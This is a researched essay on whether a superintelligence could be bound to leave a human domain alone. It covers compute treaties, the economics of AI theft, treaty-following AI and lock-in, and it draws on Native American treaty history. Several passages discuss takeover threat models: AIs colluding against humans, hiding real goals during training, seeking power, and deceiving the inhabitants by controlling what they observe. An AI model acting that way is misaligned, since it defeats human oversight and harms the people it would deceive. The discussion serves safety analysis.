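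Two of the nanny's rules could conflict. It must prevent technologies that threaten its other goals, but it also has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose. If 80% of humanity lived in the domain and voted to build a rival AI, the first rule would favour stopping them, but the second would inhibit the nanny from doing so. A non-interference guarantee would need to specify which rule takes priority, and Goertzel does not explain this.

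LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that programming a safe nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a safe superintelligence. Goertzel thinks the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically improves itself, which his nanny would avoid by staying at roughly its initial level of intelligence. This probably does make the job easier, but the nanny would still have to interpret its instructions correctly for two centuries. Goertzel would instruct it to stay open to the possibility that it has misread its goals, and he concedes that it might misread that instruction too.

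### Inventions that are too easy to misuse

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives the most careful argument for policing people before they have done any harm. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

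Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove all the glass and metal. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment. A domain of ten million people would then contain more than ten such people, and the police would have to stop every one of them in advance.

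Bostrom describes what this might take. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. Monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global economic output. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

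In Bostrom's view, a country that refused such safeguards because it valued privacy would be a "delinquent" member of the international community, however well its institutions worked otherwise. Outsiders might see a protected domain the same way if it refused all checks on AI research. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball. He also warns that the same surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and he gives no overall verdict on whether to build it.

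The argument supports close policing of AI only if superintelligence is easy to build. Leading AI systems still need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so they are more like real nuclear weapons, which need kilograms of material few countries can make. While that remains true, the inhabitants don't need to wear tags. Whoever drafts the exception has to ask which controls are needed now and whether they will still be enough later.

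### What a treaty against superintelligence would control

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the controls they think are needed now as a draft treaty. The treaty is meant for today's states, with the United States and China in charge, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. A gatekeeper would need to control much the same things.

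The limits on training an AI model are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training the model. For chips, the unit is the H100, a processor Nvidia makes for AI.

| Control | What the draft requires | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ for further training of a model that predates the treaty | AI companies |
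| Approval | Inspectors examine the code and data before any training above 10²² FLOP, and may refuse | AI companies, universities |
| Chip register | Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s go into declared facilities within 120 days, with a new list every 90 days | Data centres, a few rich hobbyists |
| Chip production | Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre | Chip makers |
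| Inspection | Monitors stay on site, and a suspected site must open within 24 hours | Staff, and anyone leaving a suspected site |
| Research limits | No prohibited work on stronger general AI, cheaper training or better AI chips, and no teaching or publishing it | Researchers, teachers, students, publishers |
| Checks on people | Interviews, monitoring of researchers' employment, auditors inside some organisations | Thousands of specialists, perhaps far more |

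The training limit is strict even by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the draft would allow. The limit on chips would affect few individuals directly, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of clusters just over the limit could move them into a monitored building and keep using them remotely.

The research limits affect ordinary life much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, but that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft doesn't restrict work on particular applications such as medicine and climate models, but the same technique can often improve both a medical model and a general one. A student who found a cheaper way to train a model to read X-rays would have to ask an official for permission to publish it.

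The draft mostly regulates training and leaves people free to use existing models, because its drafters thought in August 2025 that those models could do little to advance superintelligence. That judgement is more than a year old and may no longer hold. Once a model can do useful AI research, the authorities also have to monitor what people ask it to do, which means reading private requests.

If a country cheats, the others start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft forbids using such action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government, and the attacker must publicly name its targets and the conditions for stopping. A guarantee could copy these limits, allowing the AI to disable a machine but not to replace the people who built it.

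### Why a fixed limit fails

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for ten years, the same hardware would do the work of

3¹⁰ = 59,049

times as much hardware today. A legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one of about 6 × 10²⁸ with today's methods, nearly 20,000 times what DeepSeek-V3 took.

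To hold capability steady, the authorities would have to lower the limit to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips would reach the lower limit in about 18 minutes. A home computer a hundred times slower than a single H100 would need about three weeks, if it had enough memory and the new methods worked on small machines. The authorities would then have to inspect computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose to police research instead.

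The pace of improvement is very uncertain. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023, and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) included later stages and estimated that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computing needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A LessWrong commenter on that post thought such figures reasonable for the falling cost of reaching a benchmark score but too high for algorithmic progress itself. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computing needed falls several times a year, possibly ten times or more. It adds that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold, and that much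 of the gain may come from better data instead of better algorithms.

The draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. How soon such a model could match one trained with the forbidden 10²⁴ depends on which estimate is right. It would take about four years if training efficiency improves threefold each year, 20 months if it improves sixteenfold, and little more than a year if it improves sixtyfold. Sudden advances are also possible. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

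Progress inside a domain might be slower, because all these estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some improvements help only at large scale, and that the transformer's advantage was greatest there. Researchers with only small computers might miss such improvements or fail to see their value. A limit on computing power would therefore slow the research that makes the limit less effective, but nobody knows by how much.

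### Forbidden knowledge

A ban on studying AI takes away some of people's control over their own affairs, and more if it turns out to cover much of computer science. It also stops them from building the only thing that might ever match the AI outside. If, a hundred years later, that AI broke its promise not to interfere, people who had complied with the ban would have no means of resisting.

One reply is that states already accept similar limits on nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, and most have promised never to acquire such weapons and to let international inspectors check their reactors. Japan and Sweden are among them, and both are still regarded as self-governing. The treaty is unequal, since it lets five countries keep weapons that it denies to the rest. A domain's guarantee would be unequal in a similar way, because the inhabitants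 could not build an AI like the one that protects them. Self-government also does not include a right to endanger neighbours, a rule that the Trail Smelter arbitration applied to smoke drifting from Canada into the United States.

The comparison is good for weapons but weaker for knowledge. A Japanese student may study nuclear physics as deeply as she likes, because without plutonium or enriched uranium the knowledge won't make a bomb. Scher and colleagues do have a precedent for controlling ideas in an American law of 1946, which makes information about building atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. But when the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb in 1979, it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violates freedom of speech. The law also covers a narrow subject with few civilian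 uses, while AI methods are used in medicine, engineering and office work.

Countries can also leave the nuclear treaty. North Korea did, and has faced heavy sanctions for building nuclear weapons. The draft agreement lets a country leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it first gives up or destroys its large chip clusters. The other countries may still attack it if it starts to build a superintelligence. A domain would be in a similar position, with no other country to take its side.

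Scher and colleagues also address the objection that their controls could help authoritarian governments. They answer that the risk is greater without a treaty, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, would have unrivalled power. This answer is weaker for a domain, because a superintelligence already exists outside it and the ban would protect that superintelligence's position. But the answer still has some force, since one group of inhabitants with an obedient superintelligence could rule the others.

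### A ban the inhabitants enforce

The ban would take away less self-government if the inhabitants wrote and enforced it. Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, for example, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In the draft agreement, each country has its own agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and provide a safe way to report a forbidden discovery made by accident. A domain could add search warrants and jury trials, and could enforce the ban without any machine entering the domain.

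A domestic agency might catch a reckless company, but it probably would not raid a secret laboratory that its own government had set up. Inhabitants who feared the AI outside would have a strong motive to set one up. So the AI would need a safeguard it could check itself, and hardware is the easiest thing to check. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find a data centre of 10,000 H100s, while a cluster of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Advanced chips are hard to make in secret. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

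A domain without chip factories would have to import its chips, and both sides could count them at the border. If the domain covered the whole Earth, the inhabitants would have to close the factories or open them to inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if existing chips and the industry that makes them were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to attempt a superintelligence. With that much warning, an AI would have little reason to interview researchers or read anyone's messages.

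Giving up every chip in the draft's "advanced" category would be a major sacrifice. It would leave the inhabitants with roughly the computers of 2010 and without today's AI services, including those that help doctors. Conn describes two of Tegmark's scenarios in which humans enforce the ban themselves. In "1984" they use a surveillance state, and in "Reversion" they return to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. Giving up advanced chips would be much milder than either and easier to reverse.

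A later generation might want to reverse the ban. The inhabitants could repeal their own law, but the AI would still enforce the exception in the guarantee, so the ban would be their choice only as long as they agreed with it. The draft agreement provides for a review conference every three years. A guarantee could do the same, and the inhabitants could use the reviews to ask for looser research limits if the hardware controls had worked, though they could not make the AI agree.

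## What could make the promise hold

The inhabitants of a domain could write limits on heat, persuasion and chips into the guarantee, but a superintelligence would be powerful enough to ignore them. It might keep its promise if it cared even slightly about what humans want. Nobody knows whether it would, so several writers have looked for ways to make an AI keep a promise to people it doesn't care about.

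### Whether keeping the promise pays

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) applies economists' work on bandits and dictators to AI. It imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and tries to make as many paperclips as possible, using zinc that humans own. The superintelligence buys the zinc as long as humans can punish theft, for instance by cutting off its electricity, and punishing it would do them less harm than tolerating the theft. An AI could exploit that second condition against a protected domain by taking one valley at a time, so that each loss did humans less harm than punishing it would.

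Thompson then assumes the AI is too strong to punish. If equally strong AIs operate nearby, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, and an AI that steals everything loses much of its future income. So it takes less, and people stay. This "market for theft" protects people who can move, but it does little to protect a territory, because if everyone left the domain to escape a greedy AI, the AI would get the land.

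In the next version people have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates or the AIs have agreed not to compete. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, that a ruler who expects to stay has a stake in what the subjects produce. People who lose all their zinc this year will make little next year, whereas an AI that takes a bearable share can go on taking it. Let G be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, L what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets every year by taxing. Let δ, a fraction below 1, be how much it values something next year compared with having it now. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

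T / (1 − δ) ≥ G + δL / (1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (G − T) / (G − L)

If taking everything yields 100 tonnes of zinc at once and 10 tonnes a year afterwards, while taxing yields 40 tonnes a year, the AI will tax if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be that patient, because software has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He warns that some researchers' plan to make AIs safer by having them care only about the short term could backfire, since a powerful AI with that outlook would steal.

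The model leaves out an AI that does better without people. L is small because the people it has robbed have little reason to work and nobody else mines the zinc. But the AI could send in its own machines. If they got 50 tonnes a year out of the same ground, the condition would become

δ ≥ (100 − 40) / (100 − 50) = 1.2

which no δ can meet. Patience would then make matters worse, because the extra ten tonnes would arrive every year. This is Yudkowsky's point about horses and their hay in Thompson's terms. Thompson expects the AI to leave mining to humans because its computing power is worth more on harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. That may be true of its best minds, but a superintelligence could presumably also build simple machines that mine.

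Even where the model works, it protects people's survival better than their self-government. An AI that taxes the inhabitants gains when they work harder, so it has a reason to run their schools and break their strikes. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which a patient owner would feed, educate and give medical care to the slaves if that raised their output. His monopolist might accept a cap on its own share, because people who trust the cap produce more, and this is the closest it comes to a guarantee.

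Thompson's last version looks more like a protected domain. The AI has one chance to take what people own and no interest in their future. People produce only what they need to live on, since the AI would steal anything more. The AI may then pay them in advance to make zinc, an arrangement he adapts from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If it is too impatient to wait for delivery, it leaves them alone, because robbing people who own almost nothing isn't worth the effort. This protection lasts only while they stay poor and their land holds nothing the AI could extract itself.

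If human output is worth nothing to the AI, it has no reason to tax people or to pay them in advance. Thompson thinks such an AI would have little reason to steal either, and that if its industry harmed people as a side effect, they might pay it to stop. But people cannot pay an AI that wants nothing they make, and it may still want the ground, the sunlight and the planet's mass. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. On the figures above, a patient AI could also cause it if humans could neither punish it nor leave and it had a better use for their land.

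### Several AIs watching each other

If the AI has no reason of its own to stay out of a human domain, its rivals might give it one. Small states have sometimes survived because rival powers kept each other out. In 1839 five European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, partly because none of them wanted another to control it. Germany invaded in 1914 anyway, and Britain went to war over it, but most of Belgium was occupied for four years. Poland's strong neighbours also distrusted one another, but they agreed to divide it and had taken all of it by 1795.

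A rival AI might defend the domain if seizing the Earth would make another AI dangerously strong. That reason weakens as the AIs grow, because the Earth becomes small compared with what each of them owns. An AI with a hundred solar systems would be unlikely to fight for one planet.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even friendly superintelligences might not guarantee protection against a hostile one, because attack could be much easier than defence. For example, the attacker could start new engineered pandemics while the defenders were still dealing with the first.

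The same paper argues that it is rational for two AIs to collude if working together against human interests makes their goals easier to reach. They may also be better at colluding than people are, since they communicate quickly and might be able to inspect each other's workings. Copies of one AI, or an AI and its improved successor, may share the same goals, so ten guardians copied from one model might protect a domain no better than one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that AIs can learn to collude because it benefits them, even if their developers never intended it, and that people may not notice.

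A balance among AIs therefore works only if their interests really conflict. But Christiano thought that conflict among AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, so this rivalry could also destroy the protected domain.

### Rules built into the machine

Builders might instead try to make an AI that refuses to break the promise. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow their owners' instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The proposal is meant to make governments that deploy such agents keep their word. Ordinary treaties on AI would need intrusive inspections of how each state uses its machines, and agents might find loopholes in the text. A treaty would be partly self-enforcing if the agents refused orders that breached it.

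This proposal would work well if a government or company still commanded the AI and ordered it to seize a protected domain, because the AI would refuse. It would help less against an AI that takes orders from nobody, since the proposal assumes the AI has an owner it otherwise obeys.

Someone also has to interpret the treaty. Under the proposal, the agents could apply the standard international rules of interpretation themselves, or a special tribunal could do it. An AI that interprets its own obligations has a conflict of interest, and lawyers still disagree about what respect for sovereignty forbids.

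Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into a developer's specification for its models. They think this would at least signal what the United States intends, but they acknowledge that it would not be a guarantee. A guarantee would require every American AI to respect sovereignty every time, and developers cannot yet make models follow their specifications reliably. Users get models to do things that the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

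Their paper is about American restraint towards other countries, but much of its reasoning applies to a superintelligence. A penalty that looks enormous at signing may be trivial to a party that later holds overwhelming power, and that party's intentions may change as its power grows. Patell and Guest also use a simple model to explain why gestures of goodwill prove little, even when they require a large sacrifice. A state that plans to attack later gains even more from being trusted now than a peaceful state does, so it will make the same sacrifice. By the same logic, an AI that behaved well for decades while humans could still stop it would give them little evidence of what it would do afterwards.

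One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and destroys it if the promise is broken. An AI could keep some of its chips inside the domain and use them remotely, and the inhabitants would destroy them if it invaded. Patell and Guest worry that a party with overwhelming power could take its property back by force, or become too rich to miss it. The second worry matters less here, because the Earth has limited value to an AI and the deposit only has to be worth more. But the inhabitants would have to destroy the chips before a superintelligence that had planned the invasion could stop them. A large store of AI chips would also breach the limits that keep the domain from building a rival AI.

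Geofencing, which disables a machine when it crosses a set line, suits a protected domain better than limiting weapons to self-defence. Patell and Guest point out that a geofenced machine only has to work out where it is, whereas a weapon that may fire only in self-defence has to judge who attacked whom. However, geofencing would enforce only a no-entry rule, and the AI would have to fit it to every machine it built afterwards.

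### Who binds the successors

AI systems already help build the systems that replace them. Patell and Guest suggest that each one could refuse to help build a successor unless the successor carried the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and they see a danger in it even if it worked, because it would deliberately take away developers' ability to correct AI goals that turn out to be wrong.

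Small failures would also add up. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing the rule on intact, the chance that it survives 100 generations is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The inhabitants could do nothing about the AI's handovers to its successors, which would take place on its own machines. Much would depend on whether the AI wants the domain left alone or merely has a rule that stops it from entering. An AI that wants the domain left alone has a reason to build successors that want the same. An AI that finds the rule only an obstacle could easily leave it out when designing a successor.

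### A rule that never lapses

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, are much more hopeful that a rule could last. They argue that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, people could build institutions that would pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. States have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, soldiers changed sides or new technology changed what people believed. AIs do not age, and an institution staffed by AIs that share its goal would have no soldiers who might mutiny.

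Preserving the text of the rule is the easy part. Suppose that each stored copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of damage before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, the bit is lost only if at least two copies are damaged between checks, which happens about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. Keeping the copies far apart makes it less likely that one earthquake or fire will damage several of them.

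Applying the rule to cases its founders never imagined is harder. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds as well as text, which could be emulations of human brains or AIs that had discussed many hard cases with the founders. If a dispute arose a thousand years later over whether people with heavily edited genes count as human, the institution could start several fresh copies of a stored mind, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agreed.

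Such an institution would need uncontested military and economic dominance, and its builders would have to know how to give an AI a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues think human-level AIs would be good enough, which makes the task easier. They are less sure that an AI's values would stay the same as it learned about a changing world. If the institution feared such a change, it could keep its AIs away from ideas that might cause one and, at the extreme, halt philosophy and technology. It might also have to stop people from travelling beyond its reach, where they could build a rival. People who used their right to leave a domain could then go only to places the same institution controlled.

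A permanent guarantee would also preserve its founders' mistakes. The American constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited amending that clause before then. That clause at least had an end date, but the founders of a domain might not set one for a definition of "human" that excludes some of their descendants, or for a border that is too tight for a growing population. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly better for an institution to resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would let later generations repair the guarantee, but an AI that wanted to weaken it could try to win the vote, and today's models are already good at changing people's opinions.

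### Noticing a breach

Patell and Guest write that before outsiders could rely on built-in restraint, they would have to verify that the AI systems they know about are unable or unwilling to attack, and that there are no dangerous systems they don't know about. Checking for unknown systems might mean tracking much of the world's computing hardware.

The inhabitants of a domain would be in a worse position than a rival government. They could measure the heat and light that reached them, but an AI that surrounded the Earth would control all the light arriving from space. It could show them an untouched Mars long after it had taken Mars apart. Even if they could trust their instruments about conditions inside the domain, they might know almost nothing about what the AI was building outside it.

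People could also try to test the AI itself. Finnveden and colleagues describe running copies of an AI through simulated crises while other AIs examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They assume that the testers are about as capable as the AI under test, so the testers would also notice any clue that could reveal the simulation. Humans testing a superintelligence might miss clues that it would notice. They would most want to know what it would do if it could take the Earth without consequences, and that is probably the hardest situation for them to fake convincingly.

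A second superintelligence could test the first, but the guarantee would probably forbid the inhabitants from building one, and any they found outside might be colluding with the first. Much of the checking would therefore have to happen early, while the AI's builders still understood it and could switch it off. After that, the inhabitants would do best to rely on promises whose violation anyone could see, such as a ban on machines landing.

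### What present AI systems show

Today's AI systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, but they give some idea of how well built-in restraint works. Thompson cites four studies from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that even rudimentary systems can pursue, or show interest in, goals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining power and resources.

The findings count against relying on built-in rules alone, since an AI that seeks power and resources always has a motive to look for gaps in them. They are not evidence that AI wants territory, and a superintelligence may behave quite differently from the systems in those studies.

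According to Thompson, designers cannot yet reliably detect when or why a system will pursue such goals, and an advanced AI would have strong incentives to hide its real goals during training. People might therefore discover those goals only after deploying the AI. During early testing, the builders could still switch the AI off but might see no reason to.

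## What happened to reservations and no-contact zones

Nobody can test whether a superintelligence would keep a promise to leave people alone, but governments have made such promises to much weaker peoples. These histories are only analogies, because both sides were human and some of what ruined or saved the weaker side may not apply to a machine.

### A court victory that changed nothing

In the 1820s the Cherokee governed a territory that overlapped Georgia and three other states, and they had courts, schools and a constitution modelled on the American one. In *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), the U.S. Supreme Court described how they had given up land in a series of treaties with the United States, each time in return for a solemn guarantee of the rest, until they had little more than they needed to live on. The superintelligence in Thompson's model could take a protected human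 domain piece by piece in the same way.

Georgia wanted the Cherokees' remaining land. According to the Cherokees' complaint, the state annexed their territory, declared their laws void, planned to hand out their land by lottery and stationed an armed guard at their gold mines. A Georgia court sentenced a Cherokee man, Corn Tassel, to death, and the state hanged him even though the chief justice of the United States had allowed an appeal.

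The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that it was hard to imagine a case more deserving of sympathy, but he dismissed it because only a foreign state could sue Georgia there directly. He called the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation" whose relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. Justice William Johnson was franker about the government's expectations. He wrote that hunters would leave when the game ran out, but people who settled down to farm might stay for good, which would destroy the government's hope of getting the land. Officials had encouraged the Cherokee to farm, and their success became a reason to remove them.

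A year later the Cherokee won. Georgia had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary who advised them, to four years' hard labour for living on their land without a state licence. Marshall held that the Cherokee were a distinct community and that Georgia's laws "can have no force" in their territory (CUNY, *Case Summary Worcester v. Georgia*). The state ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it (New Georgia Encyclopedia, *Worcester v. Georgia*). In 1835 a dissident faction of Cherokees signed a treaty agreeing to leave, and in 1838 the army rounded up nearly all the others and marched them to what is now Oklahoma.

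The guarantee was weak because the judges who interpreted it could not enforce it, and because the stronger side could choose whose signature counted. A superintelligence that wanted a domain's land might also find a few inhabitants willing to sign it away, and it would be much better at persuading them than Jackson's negotiators were.

### How the reservations shrank

The Creek, who lived in Georgia and Alabama, had accepted a similar exchange by treaty in 1832. The Intercept (2020) reports that an estimated 3,500 of 15,000 died on the way west. The government promised them a permanent home and said no state would ever make laws for them. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) describe what followed. In 1866, after the Creek had sided with the Confederacy in the Civil War, the government made them give up the western half of their land at 30 cents an acre and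 promised that they would keep the rest forever. By 1900 railways had brought more than 300,000 settlers into the lands of the Creek and four neighbouring tribes, over three for every tribal member. The settlers built towns on land they could not own and pressed for a change in the law. Congress abolished the tribal courts, broke up the common land and made the territory part of a new state.

Similar losses occurred across the country under the General Allotment Act of 1887. The government divided communally held reservations into parcels, usually of 40 to 160 acres, and gave one to each eligible tribal member. It then declared the remaining land "surplus" and sold it or opened it to settlers. The government held each parcel in trust for 25 years. After that the owner owed state taxes, and many who could not pay them lost their land.

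According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, Native American land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy of subdividing reservations and selling off surplus land. The 90 million acres lost cover an area slightly larger than Germany. The National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* gives a lower figure of more than 86 million. Surplus land made up most of the loss, about 60 million acres according to Rutgers University Libraries.

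Many supporters of allotment thought they were helping Native Americans by "civilising" them through private property, and did not foresee the poverty and disease that followed, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. Congress had also heard that a few enterprising members of the Creek and their neighbours had taken over most of the valuable common land, leaving poorer members without enough for a house and farm. That injustice was apparently real, and it became an argument for ending tribal government. An AI that cared about a domain's inhabitants and had firm ideas about how they should live might reason similarly.

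### The missing signatures

The Kiowa and Comanche had a seemingly strong safeguard in their 1867 treaty, which barred anyone from taking any of their common land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 government commissioners collected 456 signatures for a deal that would open about 2.15 million acres to settlers for $2 million. The government's local agent, who would receive land under the deal, certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, which put the signatures at 81%.

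A later payment roll listed 639 men aged 21 or over, or 725 men over 18. By those counts, only 71% or 63% had signed. The tribes also complained that the interpreters had lied about the price, telling them it was $2.50 an acre when it was about $1. Congress removed the gift to the agent, changed other terms without asking the tribes, and in 1900 passed the deal as an amendment to a bill about a reservation in Idaho. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued, but the President opened the land to settlers in August 1901, while the case was still on appeal.

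In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe whenever it judged this necessary. Judges had to presume that Congress had acted in good faith, and anyone with a complaint should take it to Congress. The Court did not decide whether enough men had signed. It reasoned that the tribes were wards of the government, and that a guardian must be free to manage a ward's property in an emergency. In 1831, Marshall had used the same comparison to explain why the tribes could look to Washington for protection.

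A domain's guarantee will probably contain clauses like the Kiowa one, requiring a vote of the inhabitants before anything important changes. The Kiowa clause failed because the other side counted the voters, translated the question, and then ruled that the answer did not matter. Inhabitants could count the voters themselves, but it would be harder to stop the AI from overruling the vote, since it could always say that circumstances had changed and that the inhabitants' own interests required a breach.

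### Old promises in new courts

*McGirt* shows that a broken promise can sometimes still be enforced. An Oklahoma court had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of sexual offences against a child. He argued that only the federal government could try him, because he was Native American and the crimes took place on Creek land. In 2020 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Congress had broken many of its promises to the Creek but had never passed a law ending the reservation. Only Congress could end it, so neither settlement nor a century of state practice had done so. About three million acres, including most of Tulsa, were still a reservation for the purposes of federal criminal law.

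The decision returned no land and did not overrule *Lone Wolf*. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that Congress may break its treaties if it says so clearly. In a dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts warned that the same reasoning would apply to 19 million acres and 1.8 million people, at most 15% of them Native American. He thought everyone involved had understood for a century that the reservation no longer existed.

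The Court narrowed the result within two years. *McGirt* had put in doubt Oklahoma's conviction of a man for neglecting a child. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Court held, again by five to four, that a state can prosecute people who are not Native American for crimes against Native Americans on a reservation. The majority described reservation land as part of the state's territory, in a passage that publicdefenders.us quotes, whereas Marshall had called it completely separate. *U.S. Supreme Court disrupts criminal justice in Indian Country* (Fletcher, 2022) traces this kind of narrowing to an 1881 decision that let states try crimes on reservations when neither party was Native American.

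The four dissenters listed in SCOTUSblog's *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* had all been in the *McGirt* majority. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the fifth member of that majority, had died, and her successor voted with the state. So the scope of a promise made in 1832 depended on who held one seat on the court, and the tribes had no say in filling it.

### Peoples without outside contact

Some peoples have kept their territory without any treaty. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, covers about 60 square kilometres and belongs to India, although its inhabitants have probably never heard of India. The Indian government forbids anyone to land there under a 1956 regulation and also closes the surrounding sea for several kilometres. Officials used to visit with coconuts and other gifts, but they stopped in the 1990s and now watch from boats and aircraft. The islanders also keep outsiders away themselves.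 They killed two fishermen in 2006 and John Allen Chau, an American missionary, in 2018. India did not prosecute the islanders, but the police arrested the people who had helped Chau get there.

The Sentinelese have avoided what happened to their neighbours, the Great Andamanese. Several thousand Great Andamanese lived on the nearby islands when the British founded a penal colony there in 1858, and disease and violence reduced them to a few dozen. North Sentinel had no good harbour and nothing the British much wanted.

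The island takes up about 0.002% of India's land, a share some 40,000 times larger than the share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth. India therefore gives up proportionally more than a superintelligence would give up in sunlight by sparing the planet. Christiano could fairly count this as evidence of the slight kindness he thinks an AI might also have, but it is evidence about humans, and about a government that answers to voters and newspapers.

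Brazil used to send teams into the Amazon to contact isolated groups, leaving metal pots and knives to attract them. Many of the people they met soon died of influenza, measles and other infections. In 1987 the government's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, reversed the policy. Its staff now confirm that a group exists by finding traces of it or flying over its gardens, then mark out land around it and try to keep everyone else away. They make contact only in emergencies.

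The policy depends on who governs. In 2020, under President Jair Bolsonaro, FUNAI put a former missionary in charge of its office for isolated peoples. Prosecutors challenged the appointment, and he left within the year. Even when the agency has protected people, it has sometimes started too late. In the state of Rondônia, it protected about 8,000 hectares for the last survivor of a people whom ranchers had probably killed. He refused all contact and died in 2022.

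In a 2025 report, Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, counted at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, most of them in the Brazilian Amazon. It found that logging threatened nearly 65% of them, mining about 40% and agribusiness about 20%, and that criminal gangs, missionaries and people seeking a social media audience were also threats. It warned that half the groups could disappear within ten years. The forecast comes from campaigners who want governments to act, and nobody can count hidden people exactly, but the main threats are easy to see in satellite images.

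### Whether planned contact would save lives

In *Protecting Isolated Tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science*, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that leaving these groups alone is more dangerous than planned contact. They thought that small, isolated populations were unlikely to survive in the long run, and that most governments could not keep loggers and miners out for ever. Contact would then come by accident, with no doctor present. They argued that a planned meeting, with a medical team and interpreters who stayed long afterwards, would kill far fewer people. They also doubted that isolation was a free choice, since people who had left the forest often said that fear of violence had kept them there.

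Survival International and other critics replied that contact teams had promised to be careful before, and that FUNAI had adopted its 1987 policy after seeing the results. They argued that a government that cannot keep loggers out of a forest is unlikely to keep doctors in it for years. They feared the proposal would mostly please companies that wanted the land, and wanted governments to guard the territory instead, pointing to groups that had grown where governments had done so.

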